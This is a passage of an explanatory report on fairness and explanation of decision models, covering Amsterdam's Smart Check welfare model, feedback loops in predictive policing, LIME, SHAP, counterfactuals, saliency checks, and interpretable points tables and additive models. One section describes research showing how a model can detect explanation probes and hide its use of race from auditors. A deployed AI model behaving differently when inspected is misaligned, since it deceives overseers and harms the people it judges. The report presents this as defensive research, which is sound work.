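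Less is known about what happened in hospitals afterwards. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include a better target in a future version. The researchers also offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The 84% figure comes from a test on stored records, so it doesn't show that any hospital later enrolled more Black patients.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

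Amsterdam wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis. The journalists had the city's code and documents, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals.

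The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes, so a wrongful flag could be distressing even if the city later approved the application.

Smart Check had extensive safeguards. It used 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and a type of model designed to be easy to explain. The City of Amsterdam described it in a public register and said that an employee would check its results. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also hired consultants and sought advice from academics. It asked a council of welfare recipients for their views, and the council sharply criticised the project.

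Smart Check was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", as judged in past investigations. It therefore learned to reproduce caseworkers' opinions, which the city admitted were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

#### Finding and correcting the first bias

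The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
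| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row across groups to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch citizenship fared about 30% worse, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. On the last measure, non-Dutch applicants fared better, because flags on them were more often correct.

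Amsterdam reweighted the training data to correct the bias. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged at almost equal rates. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

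#### The live pilot

The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the city's own register). This time, Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports doesn't give margins of error for these gaps, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

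The number of investigations also rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The threshold was probably too low, because cases worth investigating were far too common in the model's training data. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. It abandoned the project in autumn 2024, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros.

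One reading is that the method failed. MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center, emphasises that the city followed recommended practice and still got a system that was neither fair nor effective. The correction worked on old applications but did not hold up on new ones, which the city discovered only by investigating real people.

The project can also be seen as a success for testing. The first test found bias before it could affect anyone, the pilot showed that the correction hadn't held, and the city stopped the project. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

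The two readings are compatible, since testing can protect future applicants even when it doesn't produce a usable model. The city would have had good reason to stop even if the error rates had been equal, because Smart Check didn't achieve its main purpose. In the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have solved this problem.

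### Whether to use predictions at all

Some critics think Amsterdam should never have built the model. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question more generally the legitimacy of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They argue that such systems tend to fail even by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

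Even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of going to hospital whether or not a nurse visits her, while visits would reduce another patient's chance from 40% to 10%. A programme that picks the patient at highest risk will send the nurse to the first patient, although only the second would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems get around this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

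Targets and changing populations cause further problems, as they did in the hospital and in Amsterdam. Developers can fix some of these problems, so the argument doesn't rule out every predictive system, but developers must still show that acting on the prediction helps. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more moderate approach. It uses validity theory, which social scientists use to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, to develop questions about whether a predictive tool is justified.

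Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to treating fairness as a property of software. They argue that it belongs to whole institutions, such as courts and workplaces, and they describe five "traps" for designers who overlook this:

- **Framing:** leaving out people who affect the result. A vendor may guarantee a small racial gap in its risk labels, but the guarantee says little about who goes to jail if judges follow the labels only for some defendants.
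- **Portability:** reusing a method where its assumptions don't hold. At the Ontario college, two corrections made this mistake by assuming that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one.
- **Formalism:** treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be lawful. A measure that counts only outcomes can't distinguish the two.
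- **Ripple effects:** ignoring how a tool changes the people who use it. A score for dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation, for which they have no score.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the answer must involve technology.

These warnings are useful, but they don't show how often each mistake happens or how much harm it does. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model an entire court system, and they suggest that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge's response to a score, when they assess fairness.

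### The comparison with human decisions

Rejecting a model leaves the decision with people, who may be less fair. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, though differently from the original model. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to do so less often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. On the old applications, the corrected model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers.

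Human review may also do little to correct a model. The hospital's doctors could see information from patients' records before deciding whether to enrol them, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, 18.3% would have been Black, which isn't a statistically significant difference. If the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen, the share would have been 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things like which clinic a patient attended, so doctors weren't responsible for the whole shortfall.

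Models can be easier to audit and change than people. Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the hospital study and the earlier experiment with names on résumés. In the hospital study, researchers could trace the gap to one variable, replace it and recalculate the results, but those who ran the résumé experiment couldn't rerun the employers' decisions with a different instruction.

This advantage depends on access, which many vendors refuse. A model can also spread one mistake much further than a biased doctor could, because every hospital that buys it gets the same target. And if a model learns from people's judgements, as Smart Check did, it may learn their biases too.

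### Feedback from decisions to data

Decisions can also change the data that a model later learns from. A patient who gets too little care has lower medical bills, which could give her a lower score the following year and make her even less likely to get help.

Predictive policing software, which uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, has a similar problem. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these records partly reflect how closely the police watch different groups. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. In each, residents report 20 offences a week, and every patrol records three more. The police happen to have six patrols in district A and four in B, so they record 38 offences in A and 32 in B.

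If the software sends all ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the next week's figures will be 50 for A and 20 for B. District A will then appear to have two and a half times as much crime as B, so the patrols will stay there. An auditor who checks the software against police records will find its predictions correct.

The outcome depends on how the police use the prediction. If they divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the figures become about 36 in A and 34 in B, and the gap keeps shrinking because residents' reports don't depend on where the patrols are. But residents may not report some offences, such as drug use. If they reported none, six patrols would record 18 offences in A and four would record 12 in B. Dividing the patrols in proportion to those records would again send six to A and four to B, so the original imbalance would persist.

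A more accurate model can't solve this if it is trained only on the same records. The police need some information that doesn't depend on the model's earlier predictions, such as surveys of crime victims or reports from patrols sent to random places. A welfare office could likewise use random checks, though these would put some people through an investigation when nothing about their application looked wrong.

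## Explaining single decisions

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know why their own application failed, and a comparison of refusal rates between groups doesn't explain that. If the lender's model is too complicated to read directly, the lender needs a **post-hoc explanation**, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built.

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce **feature attributions**, which assign each input feature a share of the output. A **counterfactual explanation** gives the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision. The main concern with all of these explanations is **faithfulness**, the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output. An unfaithful explanation can still seem sensible to the person using it, such as a loan officer.

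Suppose a lender trains a model on its officers' past decisions to predict the chance that an officer would refuse an application. The lender automatically refuses anyone above 0.60. For one applicant, the prediction depends on which facts the model has:

| Features known | Predicted refusal risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.40 |
| Income and postcode | 0.80 |

Income alone adds 0.20 and postcode alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. An attribution method has to divide the extra 0.20 between them somehow.

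### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that even a complicated model may behave much like a weighted sum for inputs close to one particular case. The method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some randomly chosen parts removed. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
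2. Run every copy through the model and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is smaller the more it differs from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded outputs, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f is the model, g is the simple sum and π(z) is the weight of the copy. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls.

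The user chooses σ, which affects the answer, and nothing in the loan application shows which choice is right. In the loan example, suppose each possible copy appears equally often and removing a feature halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting sum then gives income 0.33 and postcode 0.23. If all copies have equal weight, the figures are 0.30 and 0.20, and if removing a feature cuts the weight to a tenth, they are 0.38 and 0.28.

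Because the copies are random, two runs on the same application can give somewhat different coefficients, another source of variation, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that if the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result.

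LIME can still expose a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. The word came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The developers could confirm this by looking at the data, so they didn't have to trust LIME's exact numbers.

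### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features and the earnings are the change in the model's output. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average amount that feature i adds to the output when features become known in a random order.

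With two features there are two orderings:

| | Added by income | Added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income receives 0.30 and postcode 0.20, which add up to the rise of 0.50. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the rise, and here they are 0.33 and 0.23, a total of about 0.57. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations, includes a chart of the same kind of sum for a declined credit application. The chart starts from an average risk of 0.3, and the features' contributions bring the risk to 0.68.

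Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the shares add up to the output, missing features receive nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result doesn't show that the shares answer an applicant's question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values often don't match what people expect from an explanation. In the loan example, leaving out either feature would have brought the risk below the 0.60 cutoff. The shares of 0.30 and 0.20 make postcode look less important, although the refusal depended equally on both features.

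#### The choice of baseline

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so to treat a feature as unknown, SHAP software usually fills in values from other people's records and averages the model's outputs. The explanation is therefore a comparison with a group of people that somebody has to choose.

For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, the share of feature i simplifies to wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Suppose each extra £10,000 of income lowers the risk by 0.10, and the applicant earns £30,000.

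| Comparison group | Average income | Share given to income |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | £55,000 | +0.25 |
| All applicants | £40,000 | +0.10 |
| Refused applicants | £28,000 | −0.02 |

The applicant's income counts heavily against her in one comparison and slightly in her favour in another, although the model and the application are the same. If the average were exactly £30,000, income's share would be zero, but a pay rise would still lower her risk. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traced differences between several Shapley methods to their comparison groups. It also showed how to split an attribution into comparisons with single reference cases, so a lender can say whom it is comparing the applicant with.

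#### Correlated features

Filling in missing values is harder when features are related. Suppose a model ignores race and predicts a risk of 0.60 for everyone in district A and 0.20 for everyone in district B. Half of the applicants are Black and half are white. Ninety percent of the Black applicants live in A, and 90% of the white applicants live in B. The average risk is 0.40, and a Black applicant from district A wants to know why hers is 0.60.

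*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes two versions of the calculation. The interventional version draws missing values from all applicants. Knowing her race then doesn't change the expected risk, so race receives 0 and postcode 0.20. The observational version draws missing values only from applicants who share the known features. Knowing that she is Black makes district A more likely, which raises the expected risk to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. Race then receives 0.08 and postcode 0.12.

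Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional version shows which inputs the model used, while the observational version also credits features that carry information about those inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally, then suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the interventional result. This shortcut can produce inputs that describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for them.

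Near-duplicate features cause a different problem. Suppose an applicant's salary and her monthly bank deposits contain almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on deposits. A ranking of the features by importance must either change between the models or be unfaithful to at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The lender could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two features as tied.

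*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on credit card records from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, but those in the middle often moved a lot. The main reason in a refusal letter may therefore be fairly reliable, while the third or fourth may depend on which version of the model the bank uses. These results come from one dataset, and the instability could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

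Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that how a feature is recorded can also affect the explanation. For example, a lender could store age in years or in bands. An applicant would probably not expect that choice to change the reasons given for her refusal.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 is told that they would have got it with £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't have to publish the model to provide it.

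To find such a statement, the lender keeps the model fixed and searches for a changed application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed application x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing that target, and d penalises moving far from the real application. The search starts with a random x′ and repeats with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target.

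Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. This makes pounds comparable with years or exam points, and it tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

#### Why there are many answers

Suppose the applicant asked for a £12,000 loan and any one of these changes would have been enough. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for loan size.

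| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 1.5 |
| Loan falls to £8,000 | 2.0 |
| Income rises to £37,500 and loan falls to £10,000 | 0.75 + 1.0 = 1.75 |

All three statements are true, and the method would report the first because it has the smallest distance. If incomes in the lender's data varied half as much, the first change would have a distance of 3.0, and asking for a smaller loan would become the nearest change. Most people would also find it much easier to ask for a smaller loan than to raise their income by half. Wachter and colleagues accept that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one.

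Their experiment with law students' data shows how much the distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. When they measured distance without adjusting for the features' different scales, the search produced an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the adjusted measure, the search kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam scores to plausible values.

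It also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white. Students cannot act on that advice, but it was good evidence that race affected the model's output.

#### Advice that doesn't help

A lender can exclude race, age and other fixed features from the search, but the remaining advice may still be impractical. The method changes features separately, without a causal model of how one affects another. An applicant might take a new job to raise her income and lose the ten years with one employer that had counted in her favour. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she earns £45,000.

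A counterfactual can accurately describe what would change the model's decision and still be bad financial advice. If a loan applicant moves to a postcode where the model predicts less risk, she may get the loan but pay higher rent and be less able to repay it.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that lists of important features from attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME can also give borrowers "reasons without recourse", meaning reasons they can't act on. They propose scoring each feature by the probability that the person could get the desired prediction by changing it. If an applicant could realistically reach ten other values of a feature, all equally likely, and three would lead to approval, the score is 0.3. The method also identifies people who can't change their prediction, so a lender could tell them this instead of suggesting improvements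 that would make no difference.

### Saliency maps and randomised models

An image has too many pixels to list each one's share of the decision, so developers often use a **saliency map**, a picture that highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. People usually judged these maps by eye, and a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing.

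Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour ought to change. They ran the test on a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

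Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when the researchers randomised all the weights, whereas plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

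In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, so its maps looked reasonable even though the networks had learned nothing useful about digits. The researchers point out that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

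Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. On images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a map on that kind of image, but a method that passes could still highlight the wrong pixels.

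### Disagreement between methods

If two explanation methods give different reasons for the same loan refusal, the lender has to decide which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies about such disagreements for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and towards approval under another.

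The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features mattered most, but any two lists of five from seven features must share at least three. They disagreed more on German credit data with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The exception was images divided into patches, on which LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9.

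Two methods can explain the same decision differently and both be right, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. Users often don't know what their chosen method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses about resolving the conflict, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

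Measures of faithfulness can conflict as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers what this means for the letters in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but it allows different ways of selecting the principal ones. In the loan example, a lender could rank features by their Shapley shares, which puts income first. It could also list every feature without which the applicant would have been approved, which treats income and postcode equally.

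### Explanations that conceal bias

A dishonest lender could choose whichever explanation looked best, or build a model to produce a misleading one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a model can hide its use of a protected attribute.

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which don't look like real loan applications. A lender can exploit this weakness by adding a component that recognises such inputs. The system then decides real applications by race but uses a harmless feature whenever an input looks artificial, so the harmless feature appears in the explanation.

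This result means that a regulator shouldn't accept a lender's own explanations as proof that a model ignores race. It is not evidence that ordinary lenders build such systems, which nobody would do by accident. Matched-pair tests are harder to evade if the applications are realistic, because the system has no obvious way to tell the test applications from genuine ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence within the explanation methods, but a dishonest developer who knew about it could try to adapt.

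### What the mathematics rules out

Even an honest lender may learn little from a correctly calculated SHAP value about what would happen if an applicant's details changed. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a risk of 0.50 for an applicant, compared with an average of 0.40. SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.10 to income. A second model that uses only income could produce the same two figures but change its prediction in the opposite direction after a pay rise, because its predictions for people with quite different incomes could keep the average at 0.40. The SHAP value is 0.10 for both models, so it can't show whether earning more would lower the applicant's predicted risk.

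Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. It applies to any method that is complete, meaning that its shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature receives the share it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, which most neural networks can represent, then

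specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for models that increase and models that decrease. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and the theorem shows that no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This describes the worst case, and real models might be better behaved. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, made up of five tables, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed single features by up to 10% of their range in either direction to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the feature. Predictions of these effects from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables,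 but no method did well on the images.

The networks were small and the experiments covered only two uses of an attribution, so SHAP may still help with other tasks, such as finding a column that a developer included by mistake. But the results make it risky to read a positive share as advice to lower that feature, or a zero share as proof that the feature has no effect. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reached a similar conclusion through examples in which a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction receives a larger exact Shapley value than a relevant one.

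In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

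They also derived conditions under which explanations become informative. Restricting the model can make its explanations more useful, as with the £45,000 counterfactual. If the model could be any function, an applicant who earns £50,000 might be refused again. But if the lender guarantees that a higher income never raises the risk, the counterfactual shows that any income above £45,000 would also have been enough, provided that nothing else changed.

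### Repairs since the early results

The most dependable repair is to ask a narrower question and run the model again. A lender that wants to know whether a £5,000 pay rise would help can change the income and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs are enough to check whether small changes affect the output. If there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change, n random trials detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

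1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change in output of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92% for a single feature. Checking ten features together with a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of combinations grows quickly. That many trials take little computation for a typical loan model but could take a lot for a large neural network.

Other fixes make explanations more consistent. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more closely. This spares a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but the methods could agree and still be wrong. Ferrara used SHAP and LIME to inspect a model for unequal treatment on artificial data and found SHAP more stable. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that attributed every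 refusal to income would also be stable. SHAP also has versions for particular kinds of model that run faster than LIME.

None of this work has produced a method that a lender can apply to any model and trust for any question. The 2025 and 2026 results on near-duplicate features and complex functions suggest that nobody will find one unless developers accept limits on the models.

### What an attribution shows about discrimination

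The town with two districts shows why a zero share for race is weak evidence. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.50, it refuses 90% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. The interventional version of SHAP still gives race a share of zero for every applicant. That is accurate, since the model doesn't use race, but postcode acts as a proxy for it.

A large share for a proxy doesn't prove discrimination either. Suppose the lender uses the same model in a second town, where half of each group lives in each district. Postcode again receives 0.20 for everyone in district A, but the lender now refuses 50% of both groups. The attributions are the same in both towns because they contain no information about where Black and white applicants live.

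Even in the first town, the attribution wouldn't settle whether the lender broke the law. That also depends on matters outside the model, such as whether the lender had a good reason to use postcode and could have managed without it.

Counterfactuals can likewise reveal that a decision depended on a trait such as race, but can't rule it out. Wachter and colleagues note that if the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. If it changes only her income, race may still have mattered, because the search reports only one nearby change. They think large-scale statistics are generally better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

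An attribution is more useful once those statistics have revealed a disparity. In the first town, it would point an investigator to postcode, and she could retrain the model without it and compare the refusal rates again. But this works only if the cause is among the features. In the hospital study, an attribution of the software's scores would have listed past costs, diagnoses and medication, which all look like reasonable grounds for offering someone a nurse. The bias came from using cost as the target, which an attribution would not show because it lists only features.

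## Whether explanations and simpler models improve human decisions

The lender in the loan example needed LIME or SHAP only because nobody could read its model. It could instead have trained a model simple enough to understand without them. Readable models have helped developers find dangerous errors, but the evidence that they help the officials and doctors who use them is much weaker.

### Points tables and additive models

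The simplest readable model is a points table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests, a point for being 18 to 24 at release and a point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and loses a point for being 40 or older. One more item about prior arrests can add a fourth point. The total converts to a risk:

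| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a 50% risk of arrest. The same person would score −1 if released at 45. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The table looks like something a probation officer might have drawn up, but an algorithm chose the items and points from data. It searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

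prediction error + λ × number of items used

where a larger λ gives a shorter table. With 20 candidate features there are more than 10²⁶ possible tables, so the search is difficult, though recent algorithms can finish it in minutes for a moderate number of features.

A **generalized additive model** gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

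Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that a person can look at. A curve for age can stay flat until 50 and then rise, whereas a plain weighted sum adds the same amount for every year.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used such a model, with ten extra terms for pairs of features, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The average risk was about 10%, or −2.2 on the formula's scale. Being 86 added 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C added 1 or more. If the fever adds exactly 1, an 86-year-old who is otherwise average has a total of −0.85, a risk of 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age subtracts about 0.27 and the risk is 19%. A doctor could check either figure with the curves and a calculator.

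### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large health-care project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, meaning a 0.86 probability of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, had an AUC of 0.77.

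A less accurate method in the same project produced written rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

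The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as protective. They could have fixed that error, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they had no way of knowing what other errors the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It made the same error about asthma, but they could fix it by simply changing the weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma pattern was still there. In the model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana believes the original network had also learned the chest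 pain pattern, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

The additive model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, so the additive model roughly matched them.

A developer can repair the asthma curve by flattening it or redrawing it upwards, but someone has to decide how far, since the records don't show how asthma patients would have fared without intensive care. Deleting the feature and retraining might not be enough, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data. The curve may not need repair, depending on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*,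 considers the original model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get.

The case also depended on somebody recognising that the pattern was absurd. A harmful pattern that matched doctors' expectations would have been much easier to miss. Size is another limit. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms. They illustrated it with the six largest terms for each of three patients, and few doctors would read the rest.

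### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks developers should stop explaining unreadable models in high-stakes decisions and build readable ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the user can't tell which one. Even an explanation that gets every output right may give the wrong reasons. For example, a rule based on race could closely imitate a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record.

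Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

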